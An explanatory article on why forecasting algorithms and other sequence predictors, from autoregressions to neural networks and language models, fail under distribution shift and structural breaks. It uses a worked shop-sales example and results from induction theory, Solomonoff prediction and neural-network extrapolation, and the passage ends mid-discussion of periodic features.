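# Why algorithms that extrapolate sequences fail when something unforeseen enters

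## What does a sequence predictor do, and what can surprise it?

A sequence predictor is any algorithm that takes the observed part of a sequence and outputs what comes next. The sequence may be daily sales, hourly electricity demand, the positions of a storm or the words of a sentence. Shops use such algorithms to order stock, grid operators use them to schedule power stations, and every chatbot is built on one. Their designs differ, but they all assume that whatever produced the sequence so far will keep producing it in much the same way. Their accuracy falls when something enters that neither the data nor the assumptions covered.

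The forecast origin is the time of the latest data available to the predictor, and the horizon is how many steps past the origin the forecast reaches. A one-step forecast has a horizon of 1, and a multi-step forecast has a longer one. Forecasters write ŷ(t+h|t) for the forecast of the value at time t+h from origin t. Hyndman, in *tsCV {forecast}*, defines the error as the actual value minus the forecast, e(t+h) = y(t+h) − ŷ(t+h|t), so a positive error means that the forecast was too low.

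A fair test of a predictor moves the forecast's starting point, or origin, forward through old data and uses only the observations available up to that point. The R Project's documentation illustrates this with a series of 25 observations. The model first forecasts one to three steps ahead from observation 15. It then adds observation 16, re-estimates its settings and forecasts again, repeating the process until it has made forecasts from eight origins.

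### An ordinary day at the shop

Suppose that a shop's daily sales follow this rule:

y(t) = 100 + 0.8(y(t−1) − 100) + noise

The random noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. The long-run mean is 100, and each day keeps on average 80% of the previous day's distance from it, so the day after a good day tends to be good too, but slightly less so. Suppose also that the shop's forecasting model has this rule exactly right, so that poor fitting can't explain any later problems.

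A model of this kind is an autoregression, a formula that predicts a variable from its own past values. The OTexts textbook chapter *ARIMA models* gives the simplest version as y(t) = c + φy(t−1) + noise. For the shop, c is 20 and φ is 0.8. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* defines a series as stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelation (how strongly each value resembles earlier ones) stay constant over time. For this model, that requires φ to lie between −1 and 1. The shop's sales are stationary, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, so nearly every day falls between 85 and 115.

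A stationary series can still vary widely. OTexts counts the yearly trade in Canadian lynx furs as stationary, although it rises and falls sharply, because the swings follow no fixed timetable. A non-stationary series can still be forecast if it can be transformed into a stationary one. Google's share price in 2015 was not stationary, but its daily changes were, so a forecaster could model the changes instead. Most statistical methods assume that some such transformation will make the series stationary. The transformation must also keep working after the forecast origin, which past data cannot guarantee.

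Now for a forecast by hand. On the evening of day 40 the shop has sold 105. Tomorrow's noise is unknown and averages zero, so the model leaves it out:

ŷ(41|40) = 100 + 0.8 × (105 − 100) = 104

To forecast day 42, the formula needs the sales of day 41, which do not exist yet. The model uses its own forecast for day 41 instead and gets 100 + 0.8 × 4 = 103.2. The same step gives 102.56 for day 43. A multi-step forecast that uses each prediction as input for the next is called a rollout. In this rollout, the predictions gradually move back towards 100.

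A single number doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is, so forecasters add a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. One step ahead, the 95% interval is 104 ± 1.96 × 3, or about 98.1 to 109.9. If day 41 brings sales of 106, the error is +2 and the outcome is well inside the interval. Two steps ahead, the interval widens to about 95.7 to 110.7 because it has to account for two days of noise. Far ahead, it settles at 100 ± 9.8. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, and for a sound 95% interval it should be near 95%. OTexts warns that the calculation assumes historical patterns will continue into the forecast period, and that such intervals tend to be too narrow even when the patterns do continue.

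### Four designs, one job

Simple exponential smoothing, an even plainer method, keeps one running figure, the level, and uses it as tomorrow's forecast. Each evening the new level is α times today's sales plus (1 − α) times the old level, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the forecaster chooses or estimates. MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* expands this into a weighted average of all past values, in which the value from j days back has weight α(1 − α)^j. With α at 0.3, the weights are 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on. If the level was 100 and day 40 brings sales of 105, the forecast for day 41 and every later day is 101.5. The autoregression gave 104 and then a slide back to 100. The forecasts differ because the autoregression has a fixed mean, while the smoothing level follows recent sales.

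A neural forecaster replaces the short formula with a network of many adjustable parameters. Its builders cut old series into pairs of windows. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) describes each pair as a look-back window of past values, used as input, and the values over the horizon, used as the target. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to the targets. Amazon's Chronos-2 is a pretrained forecasting model (also called a time series foundation model), meaning a large network trained on many time series and applied to new ones without further training. It has 120 million parameters, accepts up to 8,192 past steps and returns up to 1,024 future ones, according to *Forecasting Multiple Time Series*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

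A language model does this with text. It takes the words so far, cut into units called tokens, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it and runs the model again, so a paragraph from a chatbot is a rollout. *Chronos* (2024), the forerunner of Chronos-2, compares predicting the next token with predicting the next value. Tokens come from a finite dictionary and sales figures do not, but both tasks involve modelling the structure of a sequence to predict how it continues. *Chronos* therefore scales and rounds numerical values into a fixed vocabulary, so that the shop's 105 would become a token, and trains existing language-model architectures on the result.

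### Inside and outside the data

Interpolation means estimating between cases the data already cover, while extrapolation means going beyond them. Every forecast extrapolates in time, since day 41 lies outside days 1 to 40. But the shop's rule uses yesterday's sales, not the date, and 105 is within the range of past sales. While the rule holds, a forecast is therefore an interpolation among familiar inputs, which accounts for much of the success of sequence predictors. However, the inputs can become unfamiliar, and the rule can stop holding.

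Both count as distribution shift, a difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the data met in use. Write X for the input window and Y for what follows it. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, separate the two main kinds:

- In covariate shift the inputs change, so P(X) moves, while P(Y|X), the rule from input to output, stays as it was. Seasons and replaced or recalibrated sensors often cause it.
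- In concept shift P(Y|X) changes while the inputs look the same. The usual causes are outside interventions and changes of regime.

*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates covariate shift and concept shift with traffic lights. A network that controls the lights takes the number of vehicles in each lane as input. Covariate shift occurs when traffic grows and these counts drift away from those in training. If the counts look the same as before but the queues develop differently over the next few minutes, the change is a concept shift.

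Covariate shift can do harm even though the rule stays the same, because the model has only approximated the rule, and only where it had data. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent from the training data or extremely rare in it, so the model's approximation is untested there. The shop's formula would still work, since we assume it is exact everywhere, but few real models are.

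When new inputs fall far enough outside the data, the two kinds of shift can no longer be told apart. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift can take any value when new inputs fall where the training distribution has no probability. If the shop never sold 40 in a day, its records don't determine a rule for the day after it sells 40, so nobody can tell whether that rule has changed. Chen and Xia instead pair new inputs mostly with nearby old ones and compare the outcomes of each pair. The resulting measure is well defined, but it answers a slightly different question.

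In sequences, each kind can also lead to the other. Each output becomes a later input, so a new rule soon drives the series to values that the old rule rarely produced. Huang and colleagues write that such effects are often impossible to separate in practice.

Papers use these terms loosely. Some, including *CaDrift* (2026), call concept shift "real" concept drift and covariate shift "virtual" drift, and *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) notes in a footnote that a standard definition of concept drift covers both. *CaDrift* also distinguishes four types of drift by how the change unfolds over time. Abrupt drift happens in a single step, and incremental drift happens a little at every step. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist before the new one takes over, and in recurrent drift, an old pattern returns.

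### Which surprises to ignore and which to follow

*Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting* (Hendry and Mizon, 2014) identifies three sources of unpredictability: random variation within the process, unexpected outliers and unanticipated shifts of the whole distribution. The shop's noise is random variation, which causes ordinary error. It makes forecasts miss by about 3, but the prediction interval allows for that and nobody needs to react. When a value is too far out for the noise to explain, the forecaster has to decide whether to ignore it or let it move the forecasts.

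A transient outlier is a single odd value or short burst after which the old rule still holds. For example, a coach party stops at the shop, sales jump to 160, and the next day they are back near 100. The right response is to ignore the jump, but the autoregression takes 160 as input and forecasts 148. Exponential smoothing with α at 0.3 raises its forecast from 100 to 118, and a day later its forecast is still 112.6. The damage can last longer if the odd day stays in the training data. Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook, can absorb outliers only by treating them as changes of trend. It then projects changes of similar size into the future, which makes its intervals far too wide. Nextjournal's *Facebook Prophet* recommends deleting the outliers and letting the program treat those days as missing.

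When a reading is faulty or missing, nothing unusual has happened in the world and only the record is wrong. R-bloggers' *Detecting time series outliers* (2021) gives the example of a file of daily gold prices from the 1980s in which one price was about $100 too high because somebody had mistyped it. Here too one ignores the number and fills the gap with a value interpolated from its neighbours or, at the end of the series, with the forecast itself. One exception is a recalibrated sensor, which may add the same offset to every later reading. A model that has to predict those readings must follow the offset. A gap can also be a sign of trouble. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that feeds damaged inputs to forecasting models, notes that monitoring on a power grid in emergency operation loses whole blocks of samples around the critical moment.

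A structural break is a lasting change in the rule that generates a sequence, and the forecaster should adjust to it. The most common textbook form is the location shift, in which the long-run mean moves to a new value. If a rival opens next door and the shop's average drops from 100 to 85 for good, a model that keeps pulling its forecasts back to 100 is using an outdated mean.

The rule can also change while the mean stays the same. Suppose the shop's coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Sales of 110 used to precede about 108 and now precede about 102, yet the average is still 100 and a chart of the sales looks, if anything, calmer than before. The forecast should follow this change too, but moving the level does not help because the level is still correct. Somebody has to re-estimate the coefficient. The change can be even harder to see when a model uses several series at once. Zhao and colleagues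 give the example of a market shock that changes which assets lead and which lag, while each price series, viewed alone, still looks plausible.

Outliers and breaks are patterns in the data, and an outside influence for which the model has no variable can cause either, so the categories overlap. For example, a street fair causes a one-day outlier, while a new bus stop may cause a location shift. It is sensible to follow the influence while it lasts, drop it afterwards, and add the missing variable to the model if someone can know of the influence in advance.

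A single real event can combine several kinds of surprise. In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) describe how Winter Storm Uri caused record heating demand, frozen power plants and correlated sensor outages, one after another, in Texas in February 2021. They argue that a benchmark that groups temporary and lasting failures together cannot distinguish models that recover after a shock from models that never adjust to a new regime.

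The shop gets a simpler surprise. From day 61 a road closure moves the long-run mean to 70, and sales follow a new rule:

y(t) = 70 + 0.8(y(t−1) − 70) + noise

The coefficient and the noise are the same as before, and the model, which has no variable for roads, keeps the old formula. The closure is an outside influence that produces a location shift. This is also a concept shift, because sales of 90 used to be followed by 92 on average and are now followed by 86. Covariate shift follows within days, because the new mean of 70 is six standard deviations below the old one. The forecasts should move to the new level, but a single low figure on day 61 would look just like a transient outlier. On the evening of day 60, the sales record contains no trace of the closure, and the model computes the next day's forecast exactly as it did on day 40.

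## Can past data alone settle how a sequence continues?

Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Most people continue it with 32, because each number is double the one before. But the same five numbers also count the regions of a circle. Put n points on the edge and join every pair with a straight line, placing the points so that no three lines cross at the same spot inside. The number of regions is

1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4)

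where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, and six points give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. With ten points the circle has 256 regions, while the tenth term of the doubling sequence is 512.

Both rules fit all five numbers exactly, so the numbers give no reason to prefer either. This is called underdetermination, which means that several rules fit the data but predict different next numbers. The circle rule is one of many alternatives, because for any sixth number, some polynomial produces the first five numbers and then that one. Anyone who answers 32 is using something besides the data, perhaps a preference for short rules or a guess about where the numbers came from.

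*Position* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing against universal forecasting models, gives an example closer to forecasting. The history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could be a price drifting upwards at random, or a machine approaching a set point of 10 and about to slow down. The paper's formula for the machine doesn't quite fit this history, because the machine would close a fixed share of the remaining gap at every step, going from 1 and 2 to 2.89 and 3.68 instead of 3 and 4. With enough noise in the readings, though, both explanations remain possible.

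### Hume and Goodman

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic alone can't justify it, because nature could change course without contradiction. Past success can't justify it either, because relying on it already assumes that what worked before will work again. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that any problem of inductive inference can be converted into sequence prediction, so Hume's question applies to every forecast.

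Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty in 1954. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains that even a guarantee that past patterns will continue would not be enough, because the past always contains several patterns that lead to different futures. Goodman's example was the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Continuing the green pattern predicts that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, while continuing the grue pattern predicts that they will be blue.

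The grue problem also arises in the shop example. "The long-run mean is 100" and "the long-run mean is 100 until day 60 and 70 afterwards" fit the first sixty days equally well, but only the second is true.

Goodman argued that whether a rule mentions a date depends on the vocabulary, so the date in the second rule is not by itself grounds for rejecting it. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", which is grue with the two colours swapped, the definition of "green" needs a date. It is still reasonable to prefer simple rules, but that preference does not come from the data.

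### When two rules nearly agree

Rival rules seldom match exactly on real data. More often they nearly match, and noise hides the difference. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how well it hides it. They take two processes whose root-mean-square difference over the training window is at most ε. A learner receives n observations from one of the two, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and has to name the source. Their Proposition 1 covers every possible test:

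probability of a correct answer, in the worse of the two cases ≤ Φ(√n·ε/(2σ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bound must apply to whichever source the test identifies less reliably, because a test that always answers "process 1" is never wrong when process 1 is the source.

With 100 observations and a difference of 1% of the noise, √n·ε/(2σ) is 10 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.05, so the bound, Φ(0.05), is about 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. It doesn't reach 95% until n is about 108,000. The same limit applies to cross-validation and testing on held-out data if the held-out data come from the same window.

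Observations from beyond the window help far more. If the two processes are σ apart just past its edge, the formula in the paper's Proposition 2 gives the best test a 95% chance of being right after 11 observations there. But a forecaster doesn't have those observations, because the forecast starts at the edge of the window.

The proposition assumes independent noise around a fixed curve, so it does not cover the shop, whose noise carries over from one day to the next. But the shop's case doesn't need a theorem. Up to day 60, any given sales record has the same probability under both rules, so any test the shop uses to tell them apart will be right at most half the time under one of them. Having sixty thousand days of such data instead of sixty would not change this.

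### A sequence on which each predictor fails

No algorithm can learn to continue every pattern that a computer can produce, no matter how much data it is given. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal method. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a version of the proof in only a few lines.

Call a sequence computable if some program can print it term by term. Now take any predictor that is itself a program, reads a string of 0s and 1s and gives each symbol a probability of coming next. Build a sequence against it:

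1. Run the predictor on the sequence so far.
2. Append a symbol to which it gave a probability of one half or less.
3. Go back to the first step.

Every step is mechanical, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives more than 50% probability to the symbol that follows. If it names one symbol instead of giving probabilities, it is wrong every time.

For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the construction produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is easy to continue. Adding a rule for alternating sequences would handle this sequence, but the improved predictor is also a program, so the same construction yields another sequence on which it fails.

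The proof shows that such a sequence exists, but not how often one occurs in practice. There is no reason to expect a natural process to run the shop's forecasting program and do the opposite, although an opponent with a copy of the program could. The proof does rule out a computable predictor that eventually learns every computable pattern, so the designer of any computable predictor chooses, knowingly or not, which patterns to leave out.

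### What one change of rule costs

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory describes a predictor that can learn every computable pattern but is not itself computable. It averages the forecasts of all computable processes. Each process starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simpler processes start with more weight. A process gains weight whenever it assigned what happened a higher probability than the others did.

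For sequences of 0s and 1s, the theory puts a limit on the total error, which Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, states as follows, up to an additive constant:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2)·K

The error at each step is the difference between the predicted probability of a symbol and its true probability. A predictor therefore has zero error on fair coin tosses once it assigns heads a probability of 50%, even though nobody can predict how a toss will land.

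The average includes the true process with weight 2^(−K), so it gives any sequence at least 2^(−K) times the true probability. The predictor's log loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual symbol. Summed over all steps, this loss can exceed the true process's own loss by at most K bits, or K·ln 2 in natural logarithms. The expected excess at each step is at least twice the squared gap between the two probabilities, so dividing K·ln 2 by two gives the bound.

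For a process with a 100-bit program, the gaps therefore add up to at most about 35 over an endless future, so they must shrink towards zero. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* also shows that the number of wrong guesses is finite whenever a predictor that knows the true process would make only finitely many.

If the rule changes once, at step 1,000,000, the process is still computable, but its program must contain the old rule, the new rule and the step at which to switch. Writing the step number takes about 20 bits, since log₂(1,000,000) is 19.9. K therefore grows by about 20 bits plus the length of the new rule, up to logarithmic terms, which arise partly because the program must also mark where the number ends. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives an upper limit of about 2·log₂ l bits for a number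 l, which is about 40 bits here. A million can take fewer bits than its neighbours because "ten to the sixth" is a short description, but most numbers of that size have no such shortcut.

Twenty bits add 20 × 0.347, or about 7, to the limit on total squared error, however long the sequence runs afterwards. Averaged over a million steps, that is very little, but the errors are not spread evenly. Chernov and colleagues analyse a sequence of l zeros followed by ones for ever. After the last zero, Solomonoff's predictor gives the coming 1 a probability of at most about 2^(−K(l)), where K(l) is the length in bits of the shortest description of l. For a typical l near a million, that is roughly one in a million. The longer the old pattern has lasted, the smaller the probability that even this ideal predictor gives to a break at the next step.

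They also bound the error still to come once part of the sequence is known. Apart from a logarithmic term, the bound depends on the length of the shortest description of the process for someone who already has the data. A long history can shorten the description of the old rule to almost nothing, but it doesn't shorten the description of an unrelated new rule at all. The shop is an easier case because the rule after the road closure is the old formula with 70 in place of 100, which takes few extra bits to describe.

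Nobody can run this predictor. Programs can approximate its probabilities ever more closely, but Sterkenburg points out that the user has to stop somewhere without knowing how good the current approximation is. Any fixed rule for when to stop turns the procedure into an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it again. The other weakness is that K depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, but for one given sequence the constant can be as large as you like. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that the theory either depends on an arbitrary choice of language or is essentially uncomputable. The dependence on language is Goodman's problem again, since the shop's true rule would be one of the shortest in a language with a built-in command for "switch on day 61".

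The theory is still useful for judging ordinary predictors. Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a break because it gave the new rule some weight, however small, from the start. The shop's model in effect gives one rule all the weight and every other rule zero. Because updating multiplies the weights, more data cannot raise a weight of zero.

### The error that remains when the rule is known

Suppose now that the forecaster knows the rule perfectly. Something outside the recorded series can still move the outcome, and then even the best forecast from history has an error that it cannot get below. The derivation is short. Write H for the history, U for the outside influence and e for ordinary noise with variance σ² that is independent of both. Let the next value be

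y = g(H) + U + e

For any forecast c that uses only H, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(y − c)² | H] = Var(y | H) + (E[y | H] − c)²

Forecasting the conditional mean makes the second part zero. The first part, Var(U | H) + σ², doesn't depend on c, so no forecast can reduce it. The influence therefore raises the minimum error by its own variance given the history. If the influence isn't simply additive, the relevant quantity is the variance of its effect on y.

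Suppose a coach party stops at the shop on one day in twenty, at random, and adds 60 to that day's sales only. This adds a variance of 60² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 171 to the 9 from ordinary noise, so the best forecast from history has a root-mean-square error of 13.4 instead of 3. That forecast adds 3 to the usual figure every day, which makes it on average 3 too high on days without a coach and 57 too low on days with one.

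If the coach came every day, the history would already include its 60 and the floor would go back to 9. The floor would also be 9 if the coach came exactly every twentieth day, because the record would show the schedule. If it came only on Saturdays, on a random 35% of them, the variance it adds would be 819 on Saturdays and zero on other days, or 117 on average. Learning the weekday pattern from the history would therefore remove about a third of the 171.

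Dai and colleagues state a similar result, the "Autoregressive Blindness Bound". They say that when outside interventions drive a system, any model that uses only the system's history has a minimum error above zero, "directly proportional to the magnitude and variance" of the unobserved intervention. They credit the result to Xu, Wang and Xu (2024), who argue in *Intervention-Aware Forecasting* that forecasting from history alone assumes the system drives itself, and that this assumption limits accuracy.

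The coach example shows that the error floor depends only on the variance that remains once the history is known. A coach that comes every day has a large effect but adds nothing to the floor. Neither does a coach on a fixed timetable, even though it has the same overall variance as one that comes at random at the same rate. Doubling the size of the coach party multiplies the remaining variance by four, so the wording is also wrong to make the floor proportional to both magnitude and variance. A weaker version of the main idea still holds. A model that sees only history has a minimum error above ordinary noise whenever an influence on the outcome is still uncertain given that history.

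Past data can help predict an influence that follows a calendar, persists from day to day, or responds to the series itself, as when a manager always cuts prices after a bad week. The road closure is a complete surprise on day 61, but much less of one by day 70 because its effect persists. Before it begins, a closure that the council decides on for reasons unrelated to the shop can't be predicted in any of these ways.

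An influence from inside the process can have the same effect if it goes unrecorded. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* (2020) examines data from epidemics, social media and software projects, and finds that recording only a sample of a process makes it less predictable. A count of reported infections, for instance, leaves out people who will infect others next week. More years of the same incomplete record would help a forecaster estimate the rule but would not supply the missing cases. Adding the missing influence as an input lowers the floor on forecast error if its future values are known, and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests this setting.

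### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, also apply to a forecaster who has to learn the rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with a learner who guesses on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. The three mornings have eight possible histories. There are 128 possible algorithms, because an algorithm has to fix a guess for each of the seven records it might face: the empty one, two after one day and four after two days.

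Each of these algorithms makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over all eight, each algorithm is wrong half the time. An algorithm that expects a run of good breakfasts to continue therefore does no better on average than one that expects it to end.

Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends this to the people who choose the algorithms. Two scientists who choose from the same set of favourite algorithms in different ways are themselves two learning algorithms, so there is no a priori basis for preferring one's hypothesis to the other's.

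Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the average assumes its own conclusion. If all eight histories count equally, then after two tasty breakfasts the third still has a fifty-fifty chance of being tasty, and the same would be true of the next breakfast after two hundred. The past then contains no information about the future, so every algorithm does equally badly. Wolpert put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the real world is different. They answer that equal weighting is also an assumption, which he has not justified.

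Their criticism does not refute the weaker claim that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This claim has the same form as Putnam's result, in which the predictor that repeats the last symbol fails on the alternating sequence, while a predictor that switches symbols makes no mistakes.

They propose treating a standard method as taking two inputs, the data and a model that states what the user assumes. The method can then have a mathematical guarantee that it does about as well as possible relative to that model. On this view, the user has to defend a particular assumption in a particular case, but doesn't have to prove Hume's general principle that the world is friendly to induction. On day 60 the shop could defend its assumption of a fixed mean quite well, but the guarantee depended on that assumption, which the closure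 made false.

The no-free-lunch theorem is also easier to avoid than Proposition 1. Aguilar and colleagues note that the theorem requires an unrestricted family of possible worlds, so assuming smoothness or sparsity is enough to avoid it. Their Proposition 1 requires only two candidates, both smooth. Assuming smoothness therefore can't decide between them, though an assumption that ruled one out would.

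### Carrying a model into a new domain

Theorists have tried to state how much a model can lose when it moves from the data it learned on to data of another kind. The best-known bound comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It concerns models that sort inputs into two classes, and error means the share of mistakes. In simplified notation,

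error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + D + λ

D measures how far the inputs have moved. Any two models from the class under consideration disagree at some rate in each domain, and D is the largest difference between the two domains' rates over all such pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any one model in the class achieves across the two domains. If D is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, a model that errs on 5% of old cases will err on at most 19% of new ones.

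The two extra terms roughly match the two kinds of distribution shift. Covariate shift makes D larger, while concept shift makes λ larger because one model can't be right under two conflicting rules. In the extreme case, the inputs stay the same and the new rule reverses every answer. D is then zero, but every answer a model gets right in one domain is wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1 and λ is 1. The bound is then at least 100%, so it doesn't limit the error.

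Something similar happens at the shop. Suppose the model only has to predict whether tomorrow's sales will be higher than today's. When today's sales are between 70 and 100, the better prediction is "higher" before the closure and "not higher" after it. Just after day 60, daily sales are mostly in this range or slightly above it, so the old model is wrong more often than right on many of those days.

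Users can estimate D from new inputs without waiting to learn the right answers, but λ depends on those answers.

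## What does a neural network predict beyond the range of its training data?

A neural network returns an answer for any input, however far it lies from the training data. The training data doesn't determine which continuation is right, so beyond its range the answer depends mostly on the network's design. With some designs the predictions continue in a straight line, and with others they level off or stay close to the last values in the training data.

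### Networks that continue in straight lines

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, adds a constant and passes the total through a fixed curve called an activation function. One widely used curve is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, r(z) = max(0, z), which is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. A network of ReLU units with one input produces a chain of straight segments that can bend only where a unit reaches its threshold.

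This small network imitates x² between −3 and 3:

f(x) = −6 − 5x + 2[r(x+2) + r(x+1) + r(x) + r(x−1) + r(x−2)]

The term −5x takes two more units, because −5x = 5r(−x) − 5r(x). The network equals x² at every whole number from −3 to 3 and is never more than 0.25 off in between. But its last bend is at x = 2, and it follows the line 5x − 6 for all larger x. At x = 6 it outputs 24, while x² is 36.

More units would make the segments shorter and bring the slope of the last one closer to 6, the slope of x² at the edge. With a slope of 6, the line would be 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, still 9 too low. Its error past the edge is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², the square of the distance from the edge.

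Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained ReLU networks with twelve hidden units on 5 to 150 points from the same target in this range. With more points, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the last segment stayed straight. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement came from placing the bends better.

According to Rocha and colleagues' summary, Keyulu Xu and co-authors proved in 2021 that ReLU networks approach a linear function along any direction from the origin. These networks therefore fail to extrapolate most nonlinear rules, but they can extrapolate a linear rule if the training data are diverse enough.

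A ReLU network can also continue |x| almost without error, because |x| consists of two straight pieces and the training data include the bend between them. If the data covered only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth, the network would fail on the rest, although it could represent all fifty.

A neural network can fail to extrapolate even a straight line. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, trained a six-unit ReLU network on y = 2x + 1, with inputs from 0 to 1.98. In one run, they started one unit's threshold at 2, just outside the data. No training input activated that unit, so training never adjusted it. Above 2, the unit switched on with its initial weights and added a slope unrelated to the data. The test error stayed higher than in a run with all six thresholds inside the range.

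### Networks that level off

Other activation functions are S-shaped, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which runs from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1. Far from the data, every unit is close to one of its limits, so the network outputs nearly a constant. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the output approaches this constant exponentially fast.

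In their informal summary, the network levels off at the border of the training data, but their proof concerns inputs that go to infinity, and a network's output can keep climbing for a while past the border. Rocha and colleagues fitted a sigmoid network to x² on the same range. The data stopped at 9, but the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

A network can extrapolate differently from its individual units. A single GELU unit, a smoothed ReLU common in language models, rises on one side and flattens on the other. A GELU network fitted to x² usually contains units facing both ways, so it rises on both sides. In the experiment by Rocha and colleagues, such a network followed x² more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did up to x = 6, but at x = 200 it gave about 1,100, where x² is 40,000.

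A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and outputs the average training value in each box. Beyond the range of its training data, it keeps outputting the average of the outermost box. Suppose the shop replaced its formula with a tree trained on days with sales between 85 and 115, and then sold only 60 one day. If the old rule still held, the right forecast for the next day would be 68. The tree would forecast about 89, the average for days that followed the lowest sales in its training data. A ReLU network that had learned the straight-line rule could get close to 68.

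Large networks may behave differently from these small ones. Kang and co-authors, whose work Rocha and colleagues discuss, studied networks with many inputs on eight datasets. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended towards a constant, roughly the single answer that would give the lowest average error on the training data. Outputs also can't grow without limit if the network has layers that rescale its internal values or if its outputs are confined to a fixed range. The straight-line description therefore applies best to networks with few inputs, no rescaling layers and an unrestricted numerical output.

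### Why the output gives no warning

The small network above computes 24 at x = 6 with the same multiplications and additions that gave 9 at x = 3. No step compares the input with the training data, and the output is just a number in both cases. A constant prediction in the middle of the usual range can be even harder to notice than a line that rises steeply, because it looks like an ordinary forecast.

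Networks that output probabilities have the same problem. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the gaps between scores into probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a probability of 88% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. In a ReLU network the scores continue in straight lines, so the gap can keep growing as the input moves away from the data. Hein and co-authors showed that such classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

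A separate program can check whether an input lies inside the training range, but this doesn't show whether the network's answer is wrong, since a network that has learned |x| is right at any distance from the training data. Rocha and colleagues tested this on an artificial rippling surface. For 56.3% of the distant test points, the training data determined the answer for anyone who had recovered the exact rule. Groups of separately trained networks gave confident wrong answers at those points, while methods based on distance from the data rated the same points as the most uncertain.

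### One wave, two descriptions

These designs struggle with repeating patterns, since neither a line nor a constant repeats. In 2020, Ziyin and co-authors addressed this failure with an activation function that has a built-in bias towards periodic patterns. Aguilar and colleagues changed the input instead of the activation function.

In one experiment, a network of tanh units was trained on noiseless values of sin(x) for x between −π and π, then tested from π to 3π. One version received x itself as input, and another received sin(x) and cos(x). Both had an average error of 0.3% within the training range. Outside it, the error was 155.9% for the version given x and 0.3% for the version given sin(x) and cos(x).

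They ran the same test on two pretrained networks without changing any weights. TabPFN predicts values in tables, and TimesFM is a forecasting model that received the past values of the wave in order. All errors below are for the region outside the window, as a percentage of the average size of the true values.

| Model | Without the features | With sine and cosine features |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
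| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

Without the features, the tanh network and TabPFN did worse than a constant forecast of zero, which would score 100%. TabPFN did more than repeat one value from the training data, because it scored above about 157%, the most that any constant between −1 and 1 can score here. Aguilar and colleagues nonetheless describe it as a model that does not extrapolate beyond its training inputs.

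The features work because the wave repeats. For example, x = 7 has the same sine and cosine as x = 7 − 2π, or about 0.72, which lies inside the training window. Every test input therefore has the same features as some point in that window, and the network only has to interpolate. Forecasters do something similar when they describe each date by its day of the week.

However, choosing these features amounts to assuming that the pattern repeats. Aguilar and colleagues compared the sine with a polynomial that stays within 1.1% of it on the training window:

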